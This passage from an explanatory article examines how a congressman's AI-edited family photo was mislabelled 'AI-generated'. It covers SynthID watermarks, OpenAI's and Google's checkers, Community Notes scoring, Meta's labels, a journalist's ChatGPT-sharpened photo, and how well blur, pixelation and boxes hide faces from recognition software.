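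The prompt may therefore have asked for more than hiding the frames, such as a brighter or tidier room. But a request only to blur the frames could also have produced these errors. If Khanna published the prompt and named the product, other people could try the same request on similar photographs. They wouldn't get an identical picture, since image models usually start from random noise, but they could see whether televisions and framed faces tend to go wrong in the same way.

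## What the watermark and the verification tool can show

The watermark in the first picture is good evidence that OpenAI's software produced the file Khanna posted. It can't show whether the software started from a photograph. OpenAI explained this limit on its help page before Khanna posted the picture, but earlier in the year it had said a positive result showed that its tools had generated the image.

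OpenAI uses two provenance signals for images: SynthID, the watermark in the pixels, and Content Credentials, a signed record attached to the file.

### How SynthID marks a picture

A simplified watermark shows the principle. Suppose a secret key gives each pixel i a value pᵢ, which is +1 or −1 at random. The encoder, the software that adds the mark, raises the brightness of every +1 pixel by 2 and lowers that of every −1 pixel by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. Few people would notice. A detector with the same key then calculates

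score = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and N is the number of pixels. In an unmarked picture, the key is unrelated to the brightness, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. With a million pixels, the score will almost always be between −0.5 and 0.5. In a marked picture, every pixel adds an extra 2, since pᵢ × 2pᵢ = 2, so the score is close to 2. A threshold of 1 separates the two cases. Someone without the key can't calculate the score, so people need a company's own checking page to look for its watermark.

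SynthID replaces the fixed key with two neural networks, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explained. The authors work at Google DeepMind, which developed the watermark. Their encoder f takes a finished picture x and returns a nearly identical one, f(x). Their decoder g gives any picture a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a hit. They train the networks to minimise the average of

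ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The function ℓ penalises wrong answers, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The symbol τ is a random everyday change to the picture, such as compression, included so that the networks learn to work despite such changes. The last condition limits how visible the mark can be. In it, d measures the difference a viewer would see, and ε is the most the designers allow. A stronger mark would be easier to detect but also easier to see. To check that the mark was invisible, the team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right only about half the time, as they would be if they were guessing.

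Gowal and colleagues chose to add the watermark after an image model has finished, so that one system would work with every model. Nothing in the encoder's formula depends on where a picture came from. This matters for the Khanna dispute because the encoder would mark a real photograph that a model had just redrawn in the same way as an invented scene of two men on a sofa.

The watermark would also cover more than the framed photos, because the model redraws the whole picture in a generative edit. When Google introduced an early version of its detector in May 2025, it said the results would highlight the parts of a file most likely to have the watermark (*SynthID Detector*). That might help find an AI-generated object pasted into an ordinary photograph, but it would help much less with a generative edit.

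SynthID can carry a short hidden message, called a payload, as well as the basic mark. An eight-bit payload, for example, could distinguish 256 cases. Gowal and colleagues use payloads to tell apart models, users and settings. A company could presumably use one to separate edited uploads from pictures made from text alone, but OpenAI doesn't give the public that information. The sample result for a detected watermark in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, leaves even the model and the date blank.

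Raising the detector's threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with rival watermarks by setting each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake, then measuring how many marked images it missed after everyday changes. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, had the lowest miss rate and the least visible mark. The 0.1% rate was chosen for the comparison, so it doesn't measure how often OpenAI's public page is wrong.

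### Content Credentials and why they get lost

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024, two years before it adopted SynthID. These records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each record names its issuer and can include which tool made the file and when it was made.

A digital signature protects the record. The issuer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the picture and the record, then signs it with a private key that only the issuer has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

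Content Credentials on an image don't mean that AI was involved, since camera makers and news organisations use them too. According to OpenAI's guide, its checker counts them as a match only if the signature is valid, OpenAI issued them and the record lists an AI-generation step.

The record can describe how someone created or edited a file, so it could in principle help distinguish an AI-edited photograph from an AI-generated image. But it is easy to lose, because it is stored alongside the pixels and a website that copies an upload may keep only the pixels. *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell* (McKay, 2026) noted that most social media services strip some or all of this data. OpenAI added SynthID partly for this reason, since a watermark can also be lost but often survives when the record doesn't.

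People who download a picture from X are therefore likely to find only the less informative signal. But if Khanna or a helper still has the unaltered file from the AI tool, its Content Credentials may show when the tool made it. A time during the game would support his account a little, though someone could also have generated a fake that afternoon.

### From "generated" to "processed"

The Community Note said OpenAI's tool had "confirmed" that the picture was AI-generated. In the spring, OpenAI had described its tool in almost the same way.

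OpenAI adopted SynthID and released a preview of the verification tool on 19 May 2026. In its announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said the tool would help people check whether an image "was generated on ChatGPT, the OpenAI API, or Codex". The announcement included a picture of a sample result, which OpenAI described as "confirming it was generated with OpenAI tools".

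In early June, OpenAI was just as definite on its help page, stating that if the tool found either signal, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools", and that errors were possible but rare. By August, OpenAI had changed the wording to "generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools", which could also describe a photograph that a user had uploaded, edited and downloaded again.

The version online on 26 November, two days before Khanna's post, was much more cautious. It said that a positive result meant an OpenAI tool had "likely processed" the content, but that a signal alone did not show "whether, or to what extent, the content was generated or edited" with OpenAI's tools. It also warned that a watermark doesn't show whether the model was editing something a user had uploaded, which is what Khanna says happened.

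Few people read a help page before they check a picture, so the wording on the upload page matters more. A week before Khanna's post, OpenAI was inviting people on that page to upload a file "to check for signals that it was processed by OpenAI tools", and said the result would show whether the tool had detected C2PA data, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. The result screen for a detected signal may have been worded a little differently, but in the instructions OpenAI described a search for signals and did not promise that the tool would identify AI-generated images.

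The note's author therefore claimed more than OpenAI did at the time. The mistake is understandable because OpenAI had used the words "generated" and "confirming" when it launched the tool only six months earlier, and anyone who had learned about it then could easily have missed the change in wording.

The word "generated" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's software did generate the first picture in the narrow technical sense that it produced every pixel, but most readers of the note would have taken the word to mean that the scene was invented. OpenAI's newer word, "processed", is vaguer but less likely to mislead people this way.

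### Google's checker

Google announced its SynthID watermark in August 2023, but for a long time ordinary users had no way to check for it. Journalists and researchers could try a detector from May 2025, and at the end of that year Google added a check to its chatbot, Gemini. Google opened SynthID.com to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), though Novak's article on Khanna dates the launch to September. The site checks for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao.

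Google's sample result reads that a file "was made or edited with Google AI". The wording covers both possibilities because, as Google told fact-checkers, a watermark can't show whether AI made a whole new image or only modified an existing one (Full Fact, *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*).

Journalists sometimes miss this distinction. Simons (2026) wrote in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, then a few sentences later described the site as a way to check whether AI had created or edited one.

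SynthID.com and OpenAI's page both detected the same watermark in Khanna's first picture, so the second result mainly helps rule out a fault in one of the sites. It doesn't help establish whether there was a real photograph.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found some evidence of such faults. Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Some of them could have unknowingly used an app that applied AI, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that the company saw something to fix.

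Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day, Constantin reported. At that scale, even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms. If all those files were unmarked and the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the checks would wrongly flag about 1,000 files a day.

Chatbots can add errors when they report a detector's result. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times whether Google's AI had made an image that the White House had posted, and got contradictory answers. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini appeared to mix up the results for different files within one chat. The people who checked Khanna's picture used the dedicated sites, so these problems probably don't apply to their results.

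A chatbot may also try to determine whether AI generated an image or edited a real photograph, which the watermark does not show. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Gemini to make a picture of President Trump and Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. He then uploaded it to Gemini, which correctly identified it as artificially generated or edited. But Gemini also wrongly described it as a real photograph from March 2024 into which someone had inserted Grimace, and Novak found no sign that such a photograph existed. If Khanna's account is true, the note's author made the opposite mistake by taking an AI-edited photograph for an AI-generated image.

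### What a hit does to the odds

This hypothetical example uses made-up numbers. Each of 10,000 pictures is an image generated by OpenAI's software, a real photograph edited with that software, or a photograph that no AI has touched. The detector finds 95% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the untouched photographs.

| Kind of picture | Number | Chance of a hit | Hits | Share of all hits |
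|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | about 25% |
| Real but AI-edited | 3,000 | 95% | 2,850 | about 75% |
| Untouched | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 | under 1% |

A watermark hit almost rules out an untouched photograph, even though that was the most likely of the three possibilities before the test. It doesn't change the ratio of edited photographs to AI-generated images, which is still three to one among the hits.

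Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, explains why. If G means AI-generated and E means AI-edited, then

P(G | hit) / P(E | hit) = [P(hit | G) / P(hit | E)] × [P(G) / P(E)]

The first fraction on the right is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3. Someone who instead began by thinking AI-generated images were three times as common would still think so after the hit.

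People still had reason to become more suspicious of Khanna's picture after the hit. In this example, the chance that the picture is AI-generated rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that it is an edited photograph rises from 30% to 75%. The Community Note mentioned only the possibility that it was AI-generated.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the detector works equally well on generated and edited pictures. This is plausible because the encoder processes both the same way. Even if the detector found just 90% of the edited photographs, the odds would rise only from 0.33 to 0.35.

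The false-alarm rate matters more. If it were 5% instead of 0.1%, the detector would flag 300 untouched photographs, about 7% of all the pictures it flagged. That would be a reason for caution about a picture with no other sign of AI. Khanna's first picture had warped faces and a garbled channel name, so a false alarm was unlikely.

The watermark could show only that the image was not an untouched photograph, and Khanna and his critics agreed on that once he said he had used AI. From Sunday morning, anyone who wanted to know whether the scene was real needed other evidence, such as the original file.

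### The fabricated pictures of Trump

The Trump pictures that ZeroGPT and imagedetector.com labeled as real were spreading online around 1 December. They appeared to show the president kissing one of his aides on a golf course, and they had the same kind of watermark as Khanna's first picture. Anyone who dismissed watermarks after the Khanna story would have been wrong to ignore the watermark on these pictures.

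Novak found two versions of the image of the president in circulation, one pixelated and one sharper, and both had the watermark. He didn't treat the watermark as proof that AI had generated the image, and he cited Khanna's photo as the reason. A real photograph sharpened with ChatGPT could have had the same mark.

Novak relied on other evidence to choose between the two. The woman in the pictures didn't look like the aide, and no reliable source had reported anything suggesting the scene was real. The lettering on Trump's hat was also garbled, at least in the sharper version, but that is weaker evidence because an AI edit can garble lettering in a real photograph too. Novak concluded that the pictures were "almost certainly" fake.

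The test thus gave the same result for Khanna's picture and the Trump pictures, but the other evidence about them differs. Khanna's picture shows an ordinary scene, a congressman watching football with his father, and a journalist has seen what Khanna says is the original. The Trump pictures showed something extraordinary, and nobody had produced an original.

Detectors that judge by appearance don't solve this problem, because they can miss fakes, as the two did here, and can flag real material after a slight edit. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that Hive's detector had classified an authentic café video as AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Payne had used Hive's detector on Khanna's second picture.

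When people questioned a photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in rehabilitation, PolitiFact checked it with the OpenAI and Google tools, which found no signals. It also consulted forensic specialists, including Hany Farid, a co-founder of the detection company GetReal Security. His team examined the faces, lighting and shading and found no evidence of AI generation. Such an examination can support a picture's authenticity even when a missing watermark proves little. It would be harder to apply to Khanna's first picture, where AI had changed some of the details, so specialists would learn more from the original file.

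## How real photographs come to be labelled as AI-generated

Most people who saw Khanna's first picture read a one-sentence note beneath the post rather than running a watermark test themselves. The note called the picture AI-generated and cited OpenAI's tool as confirmation. One Community Notes contributor had written it, and X showed it to everyone because enough other contributors had rated it helpful.

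Labels had already caused similar trouble. In 2024, Meta marked real photographs "Made with AI" because someone had used AI for a small correction. Less than four weeks before Khanna's post, Free Press reporter Olivia Reingold had to explain a watermark in one of her pictures.

### How a note gets onto a post

Community Notes is open to people who have actively used X for at least six months, confirmed a phone number and followed the site's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), a study of the programme. New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't. They need a score of 5 to write notes themselves, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), an earlier version of the study.

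A contributor can then write a note on any post. At first only other contributors see it, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software recalculates the note's score as ratings come in, and X shows the note publicly if the score is high enough. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reported that roughly 90% of notes never appear publicly.

According to X's *Introduction* to the programme, X employees don't write or rate notes, and they step in only when a note breaks the site's rules.

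X has let AI accounts write notes since September 2025, and people rate these notes in the usual way. Eight such accounts were soon writing 5 to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In the week to 5 May 2026, AI accounts wrote 58.84% of the notes rated helpful, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a public tracker. X publishes the programme's data, so someone could check what kind of account wrote the note about Khanna, but the news coverage of his picture didn't include this.

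### How X scores a note

X doesn't simply count votes, because a large group with the same politics could then put a note on any post it disliked. It looks for notes that people with different views both find helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the formula that the software uses to predict how person u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

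Here μ is the overall average, which reflects how readily contributors rate notes helpful. The rater term iᵤ is higher for more generous raters. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after the software has allowed for everything else, and the software uses it to decide whether to show the note.

The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ. It raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The software estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, by finding which people tend to like the same notes. It is given no information about anyone's politics.

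The software chooses the values that make its predictions fit the real ratings while keeping the values themselves small. It minimises

Σ(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the rest penalises large values. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoints. So if a note's good ratings could come either from its quality or from raters who share its politics, the software mostly attributes them to politics.

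A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1, and the overall average and the rater term add up to 0.4 for every rater. That leaves 0.6 of each helpful rating for the software to account for. Suppose also that the software has already placed every rater at +1 or −1 and applies the penalty once for each note.

Note A gets 100 helpful ratings, all from people at +1. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so the total penalty is lowest when viewpoint accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 and the note term for only 0.1. Another thousand helpful ratings from the same side wouldn't raise the note term.

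Note B gets only ten helpful ratings, five from each side. Viewpoint can't explain those, because any value that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other, so nearly all of the 0.6 goes to the note term. Note C has the same 100 ratings as note A, plus five helpful ones from the other side.

| Note | Helpful ratings from +1 | Helpful ratings from −1 | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
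| A | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 0.60 |

For years, X's guide has given 0.40 as the threshold in its main model, though the company sometimes adjusts its criteria. At 0.40, X would show notes B and C but not note A. Five people from the other side affected the result more than a thousand from the same side could have.

The note about Khanna must therefore have had some support from contributors who usually disagree, so conservatives who enjoyed mocking a Democrat probably couldn't have put it there alone.

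### Why agreement didn't catch the mistake

This system is designed to catch bias, but the mistake in the note about Khanna had little to do with bias. The author treated a watermark as proof that AI had made the whole picture. People on the left and right could easily make the same mistake, because few know the limits of watermarks. When both sides share a misunderstanding, their agreement raises the note's score.

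The note also looked easy to verify. A careful rater could upload the picture to OpenAI's page, see that the tool had detected a signal, and conclude that the note was right. The test confirmed that the watermark was there, but the note's author had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. To notice that, a rater would have had to read OpenAI's explanation of the result.

Raters also judge a note as a whole. The one about Khanna included a true and useful fact, that OpenAI's tool had found something in the picture, and it contradicted the impression that the post was an ordinary snapshot. A contributor could reasonably find that helpful while doubting the term "AI-generated". Contributors can choose "somewhat helpful" in such cases, but the author can't tell from that rating which word to change.

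The timing probably made things worse, because the note appeared before Khanna had explained the edit and its first raters had to judge it without his account. Even then, its author could have written that OpenAI's tool had found signs of AI processing and that parts of the picture looked altered. After Sunday morning, a good note would also have included Khanna's statement that he had used AI to blur family photos.

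A wrong note can do damage because notes are persuasive. In surveys during X's pilot, people who saw a misleading post with its note were 20 to 40% less likely to accept the post's main point than people who saw the post alone. Professional reviewers also rated most of the notes highly for accuracy. These are X's own findings, but they suggest why readers would believe the note about Khanna, since most notes they had seen before were probably right.

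### How notes change or disappear

Khanna couldn't have the note removed just by explaining himself. X lets a post's author request additional review of a note they disagree with, but its staff can't edit the wording. Contributors can also write a competing note or rate the existing one unhelpful until its score drops below the threshold. It isn't known whether Khanna asked for a review.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI model drafts on request and revises as contributors rate them and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. A note like that could have changed from "AI-generated" to "AI-edited" after Khanna replied. The note on his post still had its original wording when Novak quoted it on Monday evening.

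X often withdraws notes after showing them. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X had shown 43,782 of the notes (10%) and later withdrew 13,202 of those shown, about three in ten.

To find out why, the researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note went public. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% when a note appeared, and by 89.5% for notes that X later withdrew. Contributors with views similar to those of the note's author became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposing contributors gave after publication, the scores of withdrawn notes rose more than those of notes that stayed up.

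Chuai and colleagues concluded that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because they are wrong. The evidence for polarisation is strong, but they didn't check whether each note was true. They relied on earlier research that found that displayed notes were generally accurate, and on the quality of the websites the notes cited. Their data also end before X allowed AI to write notes, so notes may now disappear at a different rate.

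Organised campaigns can have the same effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* described how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. Contributors rated a note against the claim helpful within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later.

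In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes were more likely to disappear from political posts, posts by people with many followers and posts by left-leaning users. They were less likely to disappear from posts with pictures or video. Khanna is a well-known Democrat, which suggests a note on his post was more likely to disappear, but the post had a picture, which suggests the opposite. It is also unclear whether a post about watching football with his father counts as political.

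Novak's article is the last known report of the note, which may have changed since. In 2023, a contributor citing X's guide wrote that a note's status locks after two weeks (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2023). If X still has that rule, the status of the note about Khanna will lock around 12 December, so there may be little time left to correct it.

The research suggests caution about either outcome. If the note disappears, that may be because Khanna's supporters voted it down. If it stays, people with different views will have found it helpful, but they could do so without knowing what a watermark means.

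### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta had a similar problem with an automatic system. In May 2024, it began labelling pictures "Made with AI", according to *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a Partnership on AI case study that Meta submitted. Meta added the label if a file contained a standard industry signal that a tool had used generative AI. These signals included data from C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials.

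Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. The photography site PetaPixel tested Adobe's generative fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces part of a picture with AI-made content. Even editing a "tiny speck" with it triggered the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

Instagram also put its "Made with AI" label on a basketball photo that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had taken on film 40 years earlier, according to *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. Souza suspected that Adobe's cropping tool, or the way he had flattened the image before saving it, had triggered the label. If he was right, the photo was labelled even though AI had made no visible change to it.

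The files that Meta's software flagged in PetaPixel's tests did contain signals of AI editing, just as Khanna's first picture contained a watermark. Those signals showed only that someone had used an AI tool on the file, but Meta's label was "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that AI had made the picture.

Meta changed the label to "AI info" that July. It said its partners' signals had covered minor changes such as retouching, and that people could click the new label for more information. The company kept the same technical standards for detecting AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'*. Meta could therefore still label a photograph that had only a tiny edit, though the new wording was vaguer.

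The new "AI info" label probably didn't help photographers much. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* reported that people who clicked on it still saw the phrase "made with AI", followed by an explanation that the image might be entirely AI-generated or only edited. The label was less misleading at first glance, but people still couldn't tell from it which was the case.

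Meta now makes a finer distinction for ads made with its own AI tools. According to its help page, it adds "AI info" to ads that those tools fully created or "materially edited", but not to ads with minor changes such as resizing or colour correction. Meta usually puts this information in a menu in the corner of the ad. If the ad includes a photorealistic person made by AI, Meta puts a label at the top, next to "Sponsored".

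Meta can do this because it runs the tools and presumably knows which ones the advertiser used. It would be harder with Khanna's picture, which was edited with another company's software and has a watermark that doesn't record what changed. It can also be hard to separate minor edits from material ones. Khanna says he wanted a few frames blurred, which sounds minor, but the model also deleted one of them and garbled the television. His picture might go unlabelled under a rule based on what he says he wanted, but probably not under one based on the result.

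### Olivia Reingold's election-night photo

The difference between what a user asks for and what the model does mattered even more in Reingold's case. She was at an election-night party in Michigan, where the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat, and posted a picture of a woman's shoes and handbag. Her caption listed designer goods she had spotted at "Abdul El-Sayed's election night event", including Valentino heels, a Chanel bag and Rolex watches. Many readers took her to mean that Michigan's Democrats were rich and out of touch. Later that night, she clarified that the event was for the whole state Democratic Party.

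Reports give different dates for the post. Novak's article gives 3 October in the text and 3 November in a caption. The November date is right, because Reingold posted it on election night, Tuesday 3 November, according to Raw Story's *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026). The copy in Landymore's *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (2026) is dated 4 November, probably because of time zones.

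Users noticed that the picture had a glossy look typical of AI. Staff at Vanity Fair then examined the bag and shoes. They reported that the bag's style didn't match others Chanel had sold, and that the shoes looked oddly proportioned, with several punched holes in the straps that real Valentino shoes don't have. After a colleague pointed out these problems, Julia Black, a reporter at the magazine, ran the picture through a detector.

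Google's SynthID detector reported that the picture "was made or edited with OpenAI", but on Thursday morning Black wrote that detectors had "confirmed" that Reingold "used an AI-generated image". The note about Khanna later made the same leap, also using the word "confirmed". More careful wording from a detector's operator may therefore help less than hoped, because people can leave out part of it when they repeat the result.

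About two hours later, Reingold wrote that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture. She added that the woman, the Valentino shoes and the Chanel bag were all real. "The observation holds," she wrote. She also posted two photos that she presented as her originals.

Raw Story compared Reingold's own photos with the version she had posted on election night. In her own photos, the gold bag looked crinkled and uneven, with no clearly visible Chanel logo. In the posted version, it had neat diamond quilting and a crisp clasp in the shape of Chanel's interlocking Cs.

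"Sharpen" was a poor description of what ChatGPT had done. Ordinary sharpening increases the contrast along edges that are already in a photograph, whereas an image model can add plausible details that were never there. If a user identifies a blurry gold bag as Chanel, or the model classifies it that way, the model may add quilting and a logo. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* called such details inventions and "deviations from reality".

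Reingold could still be right about the bag. A logo that isn't visible in a photo may be there in real life, and the errors Vanity Fair found, such as the wrong number of holes in a shoe strap, may have come from ChatGPT rather than from the woman's clothes. But because ChatGPT may have changed such details, the edited picture was also poor evidence for Reingold's claim. Anyone who wanted to check whether the bag was by Chanel had to go back to the originals, which were less clear.

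The A.V. Club overstated the case when it wrote that Reingold had admitted the picture was not of a real person from Michigan. Reingold had said the woman was real. The writer meant that an altered picture no longer shows the person as she was, but a reader could easily conclude that Reingold had invented the woman.

Novak called Reingold's situation "very similar" to Khanna's. Both said they had given a real photograph to an AI tool for a simple edit, both got back a file with a watermark, and other people then called the picture AI-generated. But Reingold's edit was more serious, even if she didn't notice the change, because ChatGPT had redrawn the designer goods her caption was about and so changed the evidence for what she was saying. The framed photos in Khanna's picture had no bearing on his caption, which was about watching football with his father.

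A watermark or a "Made with AI" label can't show how much of a picture AI changed. The pictures of Souza's basketball game, Khanna's living room and Reingold's handbag all got a positive result. AI may have changed nothing visible in Souza's picture, but it had changed mostly background details in Khanna's and redrawn the main subject of Reingold's. Many people took each result to apply to the whole picture.

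Meta had some excuse for leaving this out, because its label had room for only a couple of words. A Community Note has room for whole sentences, and one more sentence in the note on Khanna's picture would have been enough to explain that the watermark didn't show how much of the picture was real.

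## Whether the edit protected the family's privacy

Khanna said he had used AI to protect privacy on social media, and the first picture did hide the framed family photos from people on X. But to make it, Khanna or a helper almost certainly had to send the uncovered photos to OpenAI. Plain boxes would have hidden the faces at least as well.

Protecting the family's privacy was a reasonable aim, because the people in a framed photo at home may never have agreed to appear in a politician's post, and anyone can copy a picture from X and keep it.

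### Who might recognise a hidden face

An edit hides a face fully only if strangers, people who know the family and face-recognition software all fail to identify the person.

A face is easiest to hide from strangers. They have never seen the person, so the edit only has to remove enough detail that they wouldn't recognise the face somewhere else.

People who know the family can recognise them from much less. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which viewers recognised some famous people in obscured pictures, and did better with film clips than with stills. Surroundings can also reveal who someone is. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research on video of people working from home, which found that a blur weak enough to show colleagues what someone was doing was too weak to hide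 who it was.

No edit to the faces could have solved this problem for Khanna. A cousin who has visited the house may remember which photos are displayed there. But the cousin already knows what the relatives look like, so the family loses little privacy if the cousin can identify them despite the edit.

Software is the hardest test of the edit because it can use details that people don't notice. It also needs less evidence to identify someone when there are fewer people it could be, and Khanna narrowed the possibilities by telling the public that these were family photos.

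### What each method leaves behind

A solid box gives every pixel in an area the same fixed colour. Coarse pixelation divides the area into a few large squares and replaces each square with its average. If a square contains n pixels with brightness x₁ to xₙ, each of them becomes

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

An ordinary blur gives each pixel its own average instead. This example compares the three methods on a row of four pixels from two faces, with the earlier blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼.

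| | First face | Second face |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 80, 200, 120, 60 | 120, 100, 80, 160 |
| Ordinary blur (middle two pixels) | 150, 125 | 100, 105 |
| Pixelation (one square) | 115, 115, 115, 115 | 115, 115, 115, 115 |
| White box | 255, 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255, 255 |

The blurred rows still differ, so they contain information about which face is which. The pixelated rows are identical, so no calculation could tell them apart, but this is only because the original rows have the same average. Faces with different averages would still differ slightly after pixelation, and only the box would remove that difference.

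Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta's AI laboratory proved a general version of this in *Privacy Blur* (2025). A mathematically exact blur leaves any two people's pictures just as distinguishable. Pixelation can make them harder to tell apart, and a solid box makes them identical. The researchers did not account for clues in the rest of the picture, and gave the example of a footballer whose face is covered but whose shirt still shows the team and number.

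In a generative edit, the model generates new content instead of applying a fixed formula like these. The result may keep most of the old face or none of it, so the user has to judge it.

### How often software still identifies people

McPherson and colleagues showed ten years ago that software can identify people in edited photographs even when human viewers can't. They took ten photographs of each of 40 people and blurred the faces with YouTube's tool. They then trained a fairly simple recognition program on eight of each person's blurred photographs and tested it on the other two. It named the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The researchers wrote that they were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the blurred faces by sight.

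Pixelation did no better in their tests. The program identified about 57% of pixelated photographs from a set of 530 celebrities, compared with 0.19% for guessing, but those faces were finely pixelated, with 196 squares each. In the set of 40 people, it identified 96% with only about 42 squares per face, probably because it had fewer people to choose from.

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested much coarser pixelation, with 16 squares or fewer. For ethical reasons, they measured success on digits and licence plates instead of real faces. They tried to undo each edit, assuming the attacker knew exactly how it was made. A plate-reading program could then read 88% of the characters after a light blur and 60% after a heavier one. On pixelated plates it read only 22 to 25%, no better than before the attempt to undo the pixelation. It scored 22% even when the whole plate was a single colour, so the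 pixelation had hidden nearly everything.

Coarse pixelation was less secure when the software only had to choose among ten digits. With 16 squares, a program trained on pixelated handwriting picked the right digit 84% of the time. With a single square, it was right 22% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing. This is one reason to prefer a box to pixelation for family photos, where the number of likely people is also small.

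Recent results for blurred faces vary widely. *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) compared 17 methods by measuring how often recognition programs correctly identified whether two photographs showed the same person. Guessing would be right about half the time. On a standard set of web photographs, one program was right 99.25% of the time without blur and 98.23% with strong blur.

The same blur worked better on photographs of people at different ages. The researchers set another program to wrongly match only one in 1,000 pairs of different people. It recognised 94% of the true matches without the blur and 31% with it.

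Blur protected identities even better in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026), a study of street scenes. Software tried to match each blurred face to its original in sets of 225 and 1,136 faces, and succeeded only about 4% of the time. Many faces in street scenes are small, and the study treated those under 8 pixels as too small to identify.

Faces in framed photos at the back of a living room are often small too, so Khanna's case may be closer to the street result than to the web photographs. An ordinary blur might have been enough for him, but a user can't easily tell how well a particular blur hides a face, and a solid box avoids that uncertainty.

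### Whether a generative edit hides a face

A generative edit doesn't reliably hide who someone is. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods for disguising faces on 99,928 images of 2,069 people. It counted a face as hidden if recognition software no longer matched it to the original. Three methods hid 93 to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none.

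Seven of the 12 methods were generative, and only one of those worked. It replaced the whole face, while the others made smaller changes, such as adding make-up, that could look convincing without fooling facial recognition software. Even replacing the whole face may be less reliable than this result suggests, because the same method hid only 47 to 77% of faces in the *FDeID-Toolbox* comparison, depending on the recognition program and the photographs.

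These were specialised tools, while Khanna apparently used a general-purpose image model. Such models often change faces by accident. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) found that models including GPT-Image-2 altered subtle facial features when asked for other edits, and that these changes built up over several rounds of editing. The paper promotes a rival method that preserves faces better, but its results fit the common complaint that people no longer look like themselves after an AI edit. A subtle change isn't enough to protect privacy, though, because software might still recognise a relative who looks slightly wrong to the family.

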